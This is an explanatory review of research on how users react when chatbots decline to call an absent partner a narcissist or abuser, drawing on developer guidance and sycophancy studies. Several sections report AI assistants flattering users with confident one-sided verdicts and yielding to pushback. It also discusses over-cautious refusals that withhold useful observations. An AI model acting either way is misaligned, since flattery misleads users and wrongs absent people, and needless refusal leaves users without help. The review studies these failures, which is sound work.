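# How Users React When a Chatbot Will Not Call Someone a Narcissist or an Abuser

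## What is a user asking when they ask whether someone is a narcissist or an abuser?

People now take quarrels with a partner, a parent or a boss to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, and some ask whether the absent person is a narcissist or an abuser. The assistant usually has only a one-sided account, which is one party's description of the conflict. Some assistants give a confirming reply, which agrees that the absent person is a narcissist, an abuser or something similar. Others give non-diagnostic advice, which discusses what the person did and what the user can do without assigning a disorder or character type. Users may find such advice useful, see it as evasive, or take it as a sign that nobody believes them. Few studies test that reaction directly. Most of the relevant evidence comes from research on related topics, such as how people respond to agreement, refusal and referral,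 and what happens when someone discloses abuse.

Take an invented message. A woman writes: "My partner reads my phone. He mocks me in front of our friends, and then he goes silent for days. Is he a narcissist?" An assistant could answer in any of these ways:

- Reply A: "Yes. Invading your privacy, humiliating you and punishing you with silence is textbook narcissism. You are living with a narcissist."
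- Reply B: "I can't diagnose anyone. A therapist could help you work through your concerns."
- Reply C: "Every relationship has two sides. He may be hurting as well, so try to see how this looks to him."
- Reply D: "Reading your phone invades your privacy, and mocking you in front of friends is demeaning. With days of silence on top, this could be part of a controlling pattern. I can't know from here whether he has a personality disorder, and you don't need to know that to decide what you will accept. Are you ever afraid of how he'll react? If so, a domestic abuse helpline will talk it through with you, even if you aren't sure what to call it."

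Replies B, C and D all decline the label, so a study that counted only confirmations would group them together, but they offer the woman very different things. Reply B doesn't mention the phone, the mocking or the silence, and would fit any message about any partner. Reply C implies that she shares the blame, although the assistant has heard nothing about his side and has no more evidence for this than for the diagnosis in reply A. Only reply D addresses the acts, states the limits of what the assistant can know and gives her something to do. Reply A overreaches, but it acknowledges that the acts are serious, which may be what she most needed to hear.

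### Clinical labels and conduct labels

A clinical label, such as narcissistic personality disorder, names a disorder and needs a professional assessment. The core requirement for this disorder, according to the MSD Manuals medical reference entry *Narcissistic Personality Disorder (NPD)*, is a persistent pattern of grandiosity, need for admiration and lack of empathy. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, breaks this pattern into nine criteria and requires at least five for a diagnosis, according to the systematic review *Can neuroscience help to understand narcissism?* Four criteria concern how the person sees themselves: grandiosity, fantasies of unlimited success, a belief in being special and a sense of entitlement. Four more concern other people: exploiting them, lacking empathy for them, envy and arrogance. The ninth is the need for admiration. In *DSM‐5‐TR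 Criteria and Domains for Narcissistic Personality Disorder* (Gori and Topino, 2025), 376 mental health professionals rated how much each criterion matters, and the need for admiration was the most central, with ties to both groups.

Some of the behavior the woman describes might fit the criteria on that list. The mocking might point to arrogance or a lack of empathy. Reading her phone might come from a sense of entitlement, though jealousy would explain it just as well, and the days of silence could have almost any cause. She wrote nothing about fantasies of success, a belief in being special or a need for admiration. So even if every word is true, her account doesn't meet five criteria, and it doesn't show whether he behaves like this with anyone else or has done so for years.

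That only partly settles the question, because most people do not use "narcissist" in the clinical sense. Smith, Proulx and Haddock (2025), in *How Do People Conceptualize Narcissism and Narcissistic Individuals?*, asked 202 people in the UK to define narcissism in their own words. Of the 198 usable definitions, 60% mentioned selfishness, 41% vanity, 29% poor empathy, 27% a sense of superiority, and 21% aggression, such as enjoying putting others down. By that everyday standard, a man who mocks his partner in front of friends could reasonably count as a narcissist. If the woman means something like "is he as selfish and unkind as he seems to me?", then "I can't diagnose anyone" does not answer her question.

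People also use the everyday word far more widely than clinicians apply the diagnosis. Kealy, Finch and colleagues (2026), in *Lots of Narcissism Out There, Treatment Needed*, surveyed 815 US adults and deliberately left the term undefined. Of these adults, 68.6% agreed that there seem to be a lot of narcissistic people in the world, and 59.7% said that a narcissistic person had hurt them. Population studies put the prevalence of the disorder itself somewhere between under 1% and nearly 6%. These figures are compatible because one person can hurt many others, and Kealy and colleagues think that troublesome narcissism short of the full disorder is probably much more common. Still, the gap is wide enough that a reader can infer little about a diagnosis from a "yes" in the everyday sense, and a reader of reply A cannot tell which sense the assistant meant.

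"Abuser," unlike "narcissist," is a conduct label, a term that names what someone does and that anyone can apply to acts as described. We can say that a man is abusive when he threatens his partner without assessing his personality. *Coercive Control and Intimate Partner Violence* also treats conduct and personality separately. (Coercive control is a pattern of monitoring, isolation, threats and rules by which one partner dominates the other.) Partners and family members of people with strong narcissistic features reported the control and abuse they had experienced, and rated the person's narcissism and the severity of the personality problems. The researchers then looked for associations between these ratings and the abuse, which makes sense only if the two don't always occur together. A man can control his partner without having any disorder, and a diagnosis would not prove that he had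 done so.

The one-sided account still limits what an assistant can claim. Whether reading a phone, mocking and silence amount to coercive control depends on things the woman has not mentioned, such as how often they happen, whether she is afraid of him, and what he does if she changes her passcode. But the assistant can say "if he reads your phone without your agreement, that invades your privacy", which holds whatever his version is. Non-diagnostic advice can also say "that was abusive", which describes an act, but it leaves out "he is an abuser", which classifies a person. An assistant that is as cautious about "abusive" as it should be about "narcissistic personality disorder" will withhold things it could safely say, which can also do harm.

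Online, the clinical word "narcissist" and the word "abuse" have partly merged into a single term, "narcissistic abuse". *The end justifies the memes* (Howard and Adan, 2022) defines it as abuse by people with severe narcissistic traits, distinguished by deception in which the abuser manipulates the victim's trust until she doubts her own sense of reality. Someone who learned to describe her relationship in these terms may hear a reply that withholds "narcissist" as withholding "abuse" too. This is an inference from how the term works, but if it is right, it would explain why careful wording about a diagnosis can provoke a reaction disproportionate to what the assistant declined to say.

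### What the user wants from the word

Sometimes she wants an explanation. Marsden, Hegarty and Humphreys (2021), in *Why Does He Do It?*, interviewed 20 women who had seen psychologists after violence from a partner, and asked which accounts of the partner's behaviour had made sense to them. One of the three themes was that the description "narcissist" had helped. This is the best evidence that the label can help, and it suggests that people don't want it only as an insult. The finding applies only partly to reply A, because the psychologists could question their clients and return to the subject, whereas the chatbot has three sentences. The women also valued talking more broadly about their partners' individual characteristics, including that the men were "not all bad all the time" (the title of another theme), and a flat "yes, he's a narcissist" cuts that conversation short.

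A label also makes an experience easier to describe. Men who had survived abuse, interviewed for a doctoral thesis by Rawcliffe, found some forms of abuse harder than others to put into a story, and they drew on familiar cultural narratives of coercive control and narcissism to describe what had happened. This is hardest when the abuse leaves no visible signs. Howard and Adan quote a comment from a woman who used to wish that her partner would just hit her, because other people could then have seen the bruises.

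Relief from self-doubt is closely tied to this. Howard and Adan studied women's posts in a collection of 100 popular memes and the comments beneath them, taken from four public Facebook pages about narcissistic abuse, the largest of which had more than 350,000 followers. Giving and seeking validation was one of their four main themes. One commenter, who had read her own life in other people's words, described what it meant "to know I'm not insane, deranged, overly sensitive". *Never Learned to Love Properly* (Lyons, Brewer and colleagues, 2023) found much the same among adults who regard their parents as narcissists, in 77 posts from a Reddit forum with over 691,000 users. Posters wrote of an "epiphany" about their parents, and one concluded that he was neither alone nor crazy after finding that millions of others shared the experience.

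These samples lean towards people the label served well, because those it did not help, or who tried it and dropped it, have little reason to stay on such a page. Neither study can tell how much of the relief came from the word and how much from the company of people with similar stories, which a chatbot does not provide. Lyons and colleagues concede that they could not verify whether the parents were narcissistic, although they argue that people who know someone intimately tend to judge that person's personality fairly well. One of their posters also describes a downside of having learned to watch for her father's traits, which is that she now catches herself treating things her boyfriend says as red flags when they may not be.

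Other users may have half decided to leave and want permission. Some of the posters whom Lyons and colleagues studied had cut contact with a parent, and their in-laws treated it as an overreaction. A label gives people in that position a way to defend their decision. "Narcissist" suits this purpose because much of the self-help literature, according to Kealy and colleagues, presents narcissistic people as toxic, incapable of growth and best avoided. A user who accepts that view can conclude that there is no point in staying, because the person cannot change. The general public is less pessimistic. Only 14.9% of the survey's respondents agreed that narcissistic people cannot really be helped, so the word will not mean "leave" to everyone who uses it.

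A chatbot can give someone permission to leave a relationship without labeling their partner. Bustle's *ChatGPT Encouraged My Partner To Break Up With Me* describes a woman who found her boyfriend's nearly two-month conversation with ChatGPT about his doubts. As she remembered it, the chatbot told him, based only on his account, that he should consider ending the relationship. The complaints she describes were about compatibility, her looks and her past. The case shows that an assistant can judge a relationship from one side of the story without diagnosing anyone. If the woman in the invented example wants permission to leave, the clause in reply D about not needing a diagnosis may help her more than a diagnosis would.

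Some users may also want a reply they can use against the other person. In the survey by Kealy and colleagues, 70.3% of respondents said they would hate it if someone thought they were narcissistic, which is a fair indication of how much the word can hurt in an argument. Commenters on the Facebook pages wrote about divorces and custody fights, where much more is at stake than winning a quarrel. Neither source shows anyone using a chatbot's answer against a spouse or in court. Still, a reply that confirms the label is easy to screenshot, and a user who wants one for that purpose will find replies B, C and D about equally useless, however much they otherwise differ.

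A single message rarely shows which of these the user wants, and she may not know herself. When she asks "Is he a narcissist?", she could want several of them at once.

### Helpful, evasive, invalidating

Much of the trouble in answering her comes from confusing validation with endorsement. Validation means showing someone that her feelings make sense given what she went through, as in "Anyone would feel humiliated by that." Endorsement means agreeing that her conclusion is true, as in "You're right, he's a narcissist." A reply can do either without the other. Reply A is nearly all endorsement and never mentions how she feels. Reply D endorses no diagnosis, but it shows that her distress fits what happened by calling the mockery demeaning.

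Invalidation is a response that treats someone's feelings or experience as wrong, exaggerated or unimportant. Declining to endorse can feel like invalidation to a user, particularly if other people have doubted her before, but it isn't invalidation in itself. Reply C is the most likely of the four to feel this way. One of the women quoted by Howard and Adan recalled a relative asking early in her marriage what she was doing to make her husband so angry. "Every relationship has two sides" is a politer form of that question. On the same pages, commenters reserved some of their harshest words for friends and relatives who stayed neutral. One called them "spineless fence sitters", and another said they were as vile as the abuser.

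This seems to conflict with a common explanation of why people confide in chatbots. The relationship coach Clarissa Silva told Indy100 (2025) that people can express their feelings there without fear of rejection or judgement, while friends and family bring up past mistakes. The two observations are consistent if users want an assistant that does not judge them or their history, but not one that stays neutral between them and the person who hurt them, as Reply C does.

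A user may separately judge a reply to be helpful, evasive or invalidating, and more than one of these judgements can apply to the same reply. She finds it helpful if she feels better able to understand her situation or act on it, evasive if she believes the assistant could have answered and chose not to, and invalidating if she comes away feeling disbelieved or belittled. A woman who had already been thinking about therapy might find reply B helpful for encouraging her to go, but evasive about her partner. If she also takes it to mean that she is the one who needs treatment, she will find it invalidating too. Reply D could strike her as useful and kind but still evasive, because she asked a yes-or-no question and got neither answer. Reply A would not seem evasive, and she may rate it the most helpful at the time, whether or not it is true. A single satisfaction score would hide most of these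 differences. A middling score for reply D could come from a woman who felt believed but wanted a straight answer, or from one who got a useful phone number but felt brushed off.

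## Why do developers want assistants to hold back from a verdict?

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both say they want something other than a plain yes or no from their assistants when people bring them personal problems. OpenAI mostly argues that the decision belongs to the user, while Anthropic puts more weight on how little an assistant can know about people when it hears only one side. A plain answer would, however, spare the woman in the invented example the feeling that the assistant was dodging her.

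### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

In August 2025 OpenAI addressed a question close to hers: "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" PC Gamer's *OpenAI now says ChatGPT 'shouldn't give you an answer' when asked* quotes the company's blog post, which said ChatGPT should not answer but should help the person think it through by asking questions and weighing pros and cons. The new behavior was "rolling out soon", so it was not yet in place. OpenAI also admitted that an update earlier that year had made ChatGPT too agreeable, and that it had rolled the update back. The magazine's writer thought such guardrails were in the company's own interest, which seems right, since no company wants more stories like the one in Bustle about the boyfriend whom ChatGPT reportedly told to consider leaving.

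The break-up question is about a decision, though, while "Is he a narcissist?" is about a fact. Respect for the user's autonomy is a good reason to leave the decision to her, since she will live with the result and knows what she can put up with, but it is a poor reason to withhold a fact about someone else. A woman doesn't decide whether her partner has a personality disorder, so an assistant that knew the answer would not take a choice away from her by telling her. OpenAI's statement therefore applies only where the label amounts to a decision, as it does for users who take "narcissist" to mean "leave".

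OpenAI publishes its general rules in a long document called the Model Spec. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, a summary of an earlier edition, the company asks its models to help users make their own best decisions and not to steer them with an agenda. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the October edition, which was followed by another that December, also describes human safety and human rights as paramount, which matters if a user's account suggests that she is in danger. Most of the rules are defaults that developers and users can override, so another company could build a much blunter relationship adviser on the same model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the document a framework for how models should behave. Because it sets out a goal, we can't use it to predict what ChatGPT would tell this particular woman.

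Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which it uses to train Claude. *Claude's Constitution* says the company generally prefers cultivating good judgment to laying down strict rules, except where mistakes would be very costly, where judgment may not be robust enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. Anthropic also says the constitution calls for guidance that is honest and preserves the user's autonomy. Those two aims can conflict here. An assistant concerned only with autonomy could turn every question back to the user, but honesty sometimes requires saying that mocking a partner in public is demeaning.

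Anthropic's closest guidance on the woman's question is in its system prompts, the standing instructions that Claude receives at the start of each conversation in the company's own apps. The most explicit, *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 1 September, tells Claude to avoid claims about any individual's mental state, conditions or motivation, because Claude depends on what the user types and cannot verify it. Claude also may not diagnose anyone, but it may speculate about another person's motives if the user specifically asks, and it may name a diagnosis that the user has already brought up. A woman who asks "Is he a narcissist?" has arguably done both. On a fair reading, Claude may discuss narcissism with her, and why her partner might act as he does, so long as it does not tell her that he has the disorder.

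Other Claude models have had different instructions. The 9 November revision in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) says Claude cannot diagnose any individual but doesn't mention other people's mental states or motives. The April prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, in Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026), contains neither instruction. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 have since succeeded Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

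If an instruction is missing from Claude's published system prompt, that doesn't prove much, because Anthropic can train a habit into a model without writing it into the prompt. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026), also noted that Anthropic leaves parts of the full prompt unpublished. These prompts don't apply to the service other companies use to build products on Claude, so even if they include an instruction, a relationship app running on the same model might not have it.

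### How often Claude takes the user's side

In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic also measured how often Claude falls short of its own standard. Researchers sampled 1 million claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. An automatic classifier then picked out roughly 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health and wellness made up 27% of these, careers 26%, relationships 12% (about 4,500 conversations) and personal finance 11%.

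Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the guidance conversations for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user beyond what the evidence supports. It judged whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, kept praise in proportion and spoke frankly. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of all guidance conversations but in 25% of those about relationships. Only spirituality had a higher rate, at 38%, and relationships produced the largest number of sycophantic conversations.

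One of Anthropic's examples of an overconfident verdict is a model that agrees, after hearing one side, that the user's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them. Gaslighting means manipulating people until they doubt their own memory or perception. The word describes conduct, not a mental disorder, so Anthropic is worried about more than amateur psychiatry. The verdict is a problem partly because of "definitely" and partly because of "gaslighting" itself, since two people can remember an argument differently without either manipulating the other. A common pattern in the data was Claude agreeing outright, from the user's account alone, that the other party was in the wrong.

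Anthropic offers two findings to explain why Claude did so badly in conversations about relationships. Users pushed back in 21% of these conversations, against an average of 15% in other domains, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback but in 9% of those without. In one case, a user asked whether their own text messages were anxious and clingy, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user objected. A person who asks for a label, gets a careful answer and replies "You don't know what he's like" is applying the same kind of pressure.

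But if pushback raises the sycophancy rate from 9% to 18% in every domain, its greater frequency in relationship conversations (21% instead of 15%) adds only about half a percentage point, while the relationship rate is 16 points above the overall rate. Either Claude gives way far more easily when the subject is a relationship, or it often takes the user's side before the user pushes back. The second seems at least as likely, and it would mean that training a model to stand firm under pressure fixes only part of the problem. The comparison also makes conversations with pushback look a little worse than they should, because one of the things the grader looked for was whether Claude held its position when challenged, and Claude can fail that test only if the user challenges it.

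Anthropic used what it learned to train Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. The researchers identified how people push back in conversations where Claude gives in, such as criticizing its first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail. They then wrote artificial relationship scenarios based on those patterns. Claude produced two responses to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed the constitution.

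The team tested the result on real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button, in which earlier models had been sycophantic. The new model had to continue each conversation from partway through, as if it had written the earlier replies. This is a hard test because Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation. On relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other subjects. Given the same exchange about the clingy texts, Opus 4.7 explained that the texts were not clingy but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. This is similar to the answer the woman in the example needs, because it goes back to what the user wrote and separates two things that the question had combined.

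The halving applies to a set of difficult conversations, so it does not mean the rate in ordinary use fell from 25% to 12.5%. Many things change between one model and the next, and Anthropic says it cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data. Another Claude model did the grading, and people checked only a small subset of its judgments.

The findings are quite a good warning about one-sided accounts when users ask whether someone is a narcissist, but the numbers apply less well. The researchers counted conversations in which people asked what to do, so many that only asked "Is he a narcissist?" may have been left out. A question about a boss might have been classed under careers, outside the 25%. The study also used only transcripts, so it can't show how users felt about the replies, and people may well rate the agreeable ones higher.

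Anthropic argues that wrong verdicts matter even when users like them, because people tend to follow an AI's advice. It cites a UK AI Security Institute study which found that people are very likely to do so whether the stakes are low or high. Only 22% of the users in Anthropic's sample mentioned another source of support. The true share is probably higher, because people don't list everyone they have talked to, but for some users the chatbot's opinion may be the only outside one they get.

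### The Goldwater rule

Psychiatrists faced a similar problem long before chatbots. In 1964 the American magazine *Fact* asked psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, was psychologically fit for office. Of the roughly 2,400 who replied, 1,189 said he was not, and some diagnosed him without having met him. Goldwater sued for libel and won. In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association adopted what people now call the Goldwater rule, which makes it unethical for psychiatrists to give a professional opinion about a public figure unless they have examined the person and have proper authorization to speak.

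The rule binds only the association's members and concerns only people in the public eye. Psychiatrists may still explain psychiatric matters in general, so one may tell a reporter what narcissistic personality disorder is, but not that a particular senator has it. A chatbot is not a member of the association and the woman's partner is not a senator, so the rule doesn't apply to her question. Anyone who invokes it here is relying on its reasoning that a diagnosis needs an examination and that the person concerned has a stake in who gives one and to whom.

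There are decent objections to borrowing the rule. It exists partly to protect people from public damage and psychiatry from public embarrassment, and a private chat risks neither unless the user shares the reply. Therapists also discuss their clients' absent partners all the time, and could hardly help anyone otherwise. Some of the women whom Marsden and colleagues interviewed said that the description "narcissist" had helped them make sense of a violent partner.

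An examination is not always the better source of evidence, either. A woman who has lived with a man for six years has seen him when he is tired, when he is frustrated and when no one else is watching, while a clinician might see him for an hour on his best behavior. Lyons and colleagues similarly argue that people judge the personalities of those close to them fairly well.

This last objection is the most serious, but it supports relying on the woman's knowledge more than the assistant's. She lived through the six years, while the assistant has only three sentences that she chose while upset. A therapist will also see her again and can withdraw a description that no longer fits. An assistant can learn more by asking questions over a long conversation, but it will still know less than she does because all its information comes from one person.

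The psychiatrists' rule against diagnosing someone they haven't examined makes sense for clinical labels even in private, although the reason is a lack of evidence rather than professional etiquette. The rule still lets psychiatrists speak in general terms, so an assistant that follows its spirit can explain what the disorder involves, which parts of the user's account bear on it, and what the account leaves out. An assistant that says only "I can't diagnose anyone" is stricter than the rule requires.

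### What a one-sided account can show

Calculating how weak the evidence is requires a starting probability and a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely an account like this one is if the man has the disorder than if he does not.

Population studies put the prevalence of the disorder at nearly 6% at most. At 6%, 60 of 1,000 male partners would have it and 940 would not. As an illustration, if half of the 60 behaved in a way that would lead someone to write a message like the woman's, and 10% of the 940 did too because they were jealous, immature, drinking too much or unkind, the likelihood ratio would be 5 (50% divided by 10%). Nobody has measured this ratio for messages to chatbots. With these numbers, 30 women whose partners have the disorder would write in, along with 94 whose partners do not, so only 24% of the 124 messages would be about a man with the disorder.

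A reader may think that the 5 is too low, or that the 6% rate is. The rate is presumably higher among men whom somebody suspects than in the population, because people do not write to a chatbot about partners chosen at random. The table shows the probability of the disorder under other assumptions, including a rate of 20%, which is a guess for the suspected group.

| Starting probability | Likelihood ratio 5 | Likelihood ratio 10 | Likelihood ratio 20 |
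|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 9% | 17% |
| 6% | 24% | 39% | 56% |
| 20% | 56% | 71% | 83% |

The bottom right corner is the best case for reply A, and even there the assistant would be wrong about one man in six. The figure in that corner also probably counts some evidence twice. If the woman's suspicion has already raised the starting figure from 6% to 20%, the incidents that made her suspicious can't count again at full strength in the likelihood ratio. To reach 95% from 6%, the account would have to be about 300 times as likely to come from the partner of a man with the disorder as from the partner of a man without it. It's hard to see how three incidents could be such strong evidence when jealousy or a bad temper would produce the same three.

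Ten more incidents described by the same person add less evidence than ten independent reports would, because that person selected them all from the same memory and in the same anger. A large amount of one-sided detail is such an effective form of pressure in Anthropic's study because each new incident makes the story more vivid, and a model can easily treat that vividness as proof. A hurt partner has the least reason to mention the details that would change the estimate most, such as how the accused partner treats other people and whether he was like this ten years ago.

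All of this concerns narcissistic personality disorder. If the woman means "narcissist" in the everyday sense, an assistant could skip the arithmetic and tell her that what she describes sounds selfish and unkind.

### Why this does not stop an assistant from naming the acts

The calculation is about inferring a hidden cause from behavior that several causes could produce. Calling the phone-reading an invasion of privacy requires no such inference, because it is one whether the man is jealous or a narcissist.

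Suppose the assistant had a video of everything the woman reports. The invasion of privacy would then be beyond dispute, but the probability that he has the disorder would still be one of those in the table, because her honesty was never the main obstacle to the diagnosis. Nearly all the doubt about his conduct is about whether her account is complete. A condition such as "without your agreement" covers the possibility that the couple decided to share their phones after one of them had an affair.

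"Controlling" needs slightly more care, because people use it for both the effect of an act and the motive behind it. If the woman has stopped writing to a friend because her partner reads the messages, his reading them is controlling in effect, whatever he intends. "He does it to control you" is a claim about motive, and the caution about such claims in Anthropic's September prompt is justified. "Gaslighting" is harder still, because the word implies intent, and whether it applies often depends on an event that the two people remember differently. "Coercive control" is a claim about a pattern, so an assistant would need to ask further questions, some of which appear in reply D.

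The two kinds of mistake also differ in how much harm they do. If the assistant says that the phone-reading is invasive and she had in fact agreed to it, she can correct the assistant in a sentence and little harm follows. If the assistant avoids saying "that sounds controlling" because it treats the phrase as a diagnosis, a woman who is in danger may conclude that nothing much is wrong. Models already make errors in recognizing partner violence, and such a policy would encourage more of them.

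## Do users prefer an assistant that confirms the label?

No published experiment appears to test this directly. Such a test would give some people who ask about a partner, parent or boss a reply that confirms the label, give others non-diagnostic advice, and compare their reactions. Researchers have instead looked at how people rate conversations in which an assistant passed judgment, how they respond when it sides with them in a quarrel, and what they write about assistants that agree with everything. People generally like agreement, but it is much harder to tell whether they like the label, because the agreeable assistants in these studies also sympathized and made excuses for the user, while the others were often colder or harsher than reply D.

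### Verdicts about partners in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the best view of labeling in everyday use. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic or the University of Toronto, studied 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They were looking for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leads users to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against what they care about. To protect privacy, Claude models rated the conversations and summarized groups of similar ones.

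One of those groups closely resembles the woman's situation. Users discussed romantic partners over 15 to more than 200 exchanges and asked questions such as "is this manipulation". Claude called partners "abusive", "gaslighting" or "narcissistic", told users to leave or block them, and did little to help users work out what treatment they were willing to accept. The users accepted these verdicts. Across all the conversations in which Claude might have replaced the user's moral judgment with its own, users very often asked for a verdict and rarely pushed back.

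That lack of objection is limited evidence, because the researchers selected conversations in which Claude was already giving verdicts, and a user who has just heard "yes, he's a narcissist" has little to object to. Users pushed back more often in Anthropic's study of personal guidance, which did not select for verdicts. The two samples are very different, but the results are compatible with people objecting mainly when an assistant withholds the answer they came for.

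Other models share this habit. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) compared 72 replies from GPT, Claude and Gemini to ambiguous social situations and found that the models overwhelmingly settled on an interpretation instead of leaving the question open. They were also more likely to side with the narrator when the account was in the first person. Many users may therefore have rarely received a reply like D and have little to compare reply A with.

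Severe cases of each kind of disempowerment potential were rare, occurring in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. When Sharma and colleagues included moderate cases, the rate for relationships and lifestyle was about 8%, the highest of any subject. That figure covers much more than labels, such as Claude writing a user's messages to a partner word for word. Claims like "he is clearly a narcissist" were among the ways Claude might distort a user's beliefs, but plain sycophantic agreement was more common.

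The category also mixes validation with endorsement. In the group about partners, the summary lists Claude calling users' feelings "valid" alongside Claude calling partners narcissistic. Some of the partners Claude called abusive must have been abusive. The models that rated the conversations could assess how confidently Claude passed judgment, but not whether it was right.

To gauge users' opinions, the team used a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions, from late 2024 to late 2025, that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations flagged for moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. This held for all three kinds of potential and was consistent across subjects.

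These ratings are decent evidence that users don't mind such conversations, but poor evidence about whether they want an assistant to confirm that someone is a "narcissist". The flagged conversations also included ones in which Claude confirmed conspiracies or told users that they were prophets. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so someone might have clicked thumbs-up for the sympathy or for a well-written text message. Users also chose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer.

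Another result in the same paper makes it seem less likely that users have a strong general preference for verdicts. Developers train assistants partly with preference models, which score replies in place of human raters. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts to elicit disempowering replies from Claude, generated 32 answers to each, and used a preference model to select among them. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as the rest. But Anthropic had trained that preference model to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may have canceled out a human preference for verdicts.

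### When the assistant takes the user's side

Experiments can avoid some of these problems because the researchers decide who gets which answer. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, about 1,600 people imagined themselves in a conflict taken from a Reddit forum where posters ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had judged that the poster did. Participants then read a reply that either approved of the behavior or agreed with that judgment.

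In the third, more realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a past conflict from their own lives with an assistant in a live conversation of eight rounds. The researchers set up the assistant to either endorse or disapprove of what the participant had done. Participants who got the endorsing version rated its replies about 9% higher in quality, reported 6 to 9% more trust, and were 13% more likely to say they would come back with similar questions. They also felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for instance by apologizing.

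On the seven-point scales, endorsement raised participants' belief that they were right by about one point, but raised their rating of the replies by only about half a point. Many participants called the sycophantic version "objective", "fair" or "honest", so someone who gets reply A could easily take it for an impartial assessment.

These results don't show that the woman would prefer reply A to reply D, because the other assistant in the experiment told people that they were in the wrong. For her, the equivalent would be something like "You were wrong to confront him about your phone", which is harsher than even reply C. Declining to diagnose her partner doesn't criticize her. Some of the difference in ratings probably reflects people's dislike of being blamed.

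How strongly users prefer a confirming assistant may depend on the alternative. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment on online discussions in which average trust was 5.17 for a chatbot that reinforced participants' opinions and 4.56 for one that opposed them. A balanced chatbot scored 5.49, slightly more than the reinforcing one. If Cheng and colleagues had compared their endorsing assistant with a balanced one, its advantage might have been much smaller. But people who want balance when arguing about an issue with strangers may still want a chatbot to take their side when they ask about their own partner.

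Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition and explain that participants often took neutral replies as quiet approval. Reply D calls the mocking demeaning and mentions a controlling pattern, so the woman might likewise think the assistant had more or less said yes.

The conflicts were different too. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they asked for ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts so that opinions could shift and nobody would have to relive something distressing. Participants were also assessing their own behavior, whereas the woman is asking about someone else's. The experiments are therefore more informative about a user who asks "Was I wrong to shout at him?" than about one who asks whether he is a narcissist or an abuser.

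### Agreement or understanding?

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test because it included a neutral assistant. It compared three versions of the same model, one that agreed with users, one that offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, and one that challenged them. In one experiment, 500 people described a personal situation, talked briefly with each version without knowing which was which, and chose the one they would most like to continue with.

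Of the three versions, 54.6% of people preferred the agreeable one, compared with the third it would have received in an even split. People who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. The remaining 45% preferred an assistant that stayed neutral or argued with them, so most users probably wouldn't leave because an assistant declined to confirm the label.

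Even this neutral assistant was colder than reply D. The researchers had the model write an ordinary reply, then ran a second step to remove any validating or affirming language. That step would remove both "You're right, he's a narcissist" and "Anyone would feel humiliated by that." The people who preferred the agreeable version may have liked its endorsement, its validation or both. None of the three versions offered validation without endorsement, as reply D does.

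Some evidence suggests that validation matters more. In another of the experiments, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either the agreeable or the neutral version. They rated the agreeable one higher for emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations) and for making them feel validated and recognizing their strengths (by 0.73). The gap for certainty, meaning confidence and clarity about what to do next, was smaller at 0.39, and ratings for practical advice and new perspectives did not clearly differ. Certainty is the closest of these to what a plain "yes" provides. When the researchers followed people for three weeks, the agreeable version's gains as a source of advice were also explained by feeling understood and being in a better mood, not by greater certainty.

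However, in one of their experiments with imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone of the replies, and a warm, human-like style made no significant difference to how people rated the quality of the reply or whether they would return. So a friendly tone alone is not enough to make users prefer a reply. But tone is different from validation, which depends on what the assistant says about your feelings, and an assistant can tell you in a friendly tone that you behaved badly.

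If people mainly want to feel understood, a warning that the assistant is biased should not put them off much. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested such warnings in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. All 2,610 participants talked to a sycophantic assistant about a real conflict. Some saw no banner above the chat. Others saw a banner saying that the chatbot was AI, a second version adding that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or a third that also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

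The plain AI notice had no detectable effect. The two stronger warnings slightly lowered trust, perceived objectivity and willingness to return, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. They did not lower people's sense of being understood, or reliably change how right people thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. A small benefit is still possible, because the estimates are consistent with the stronger warnings reducing people's belief in their own rightness by as much as 0.2 standard deviations.

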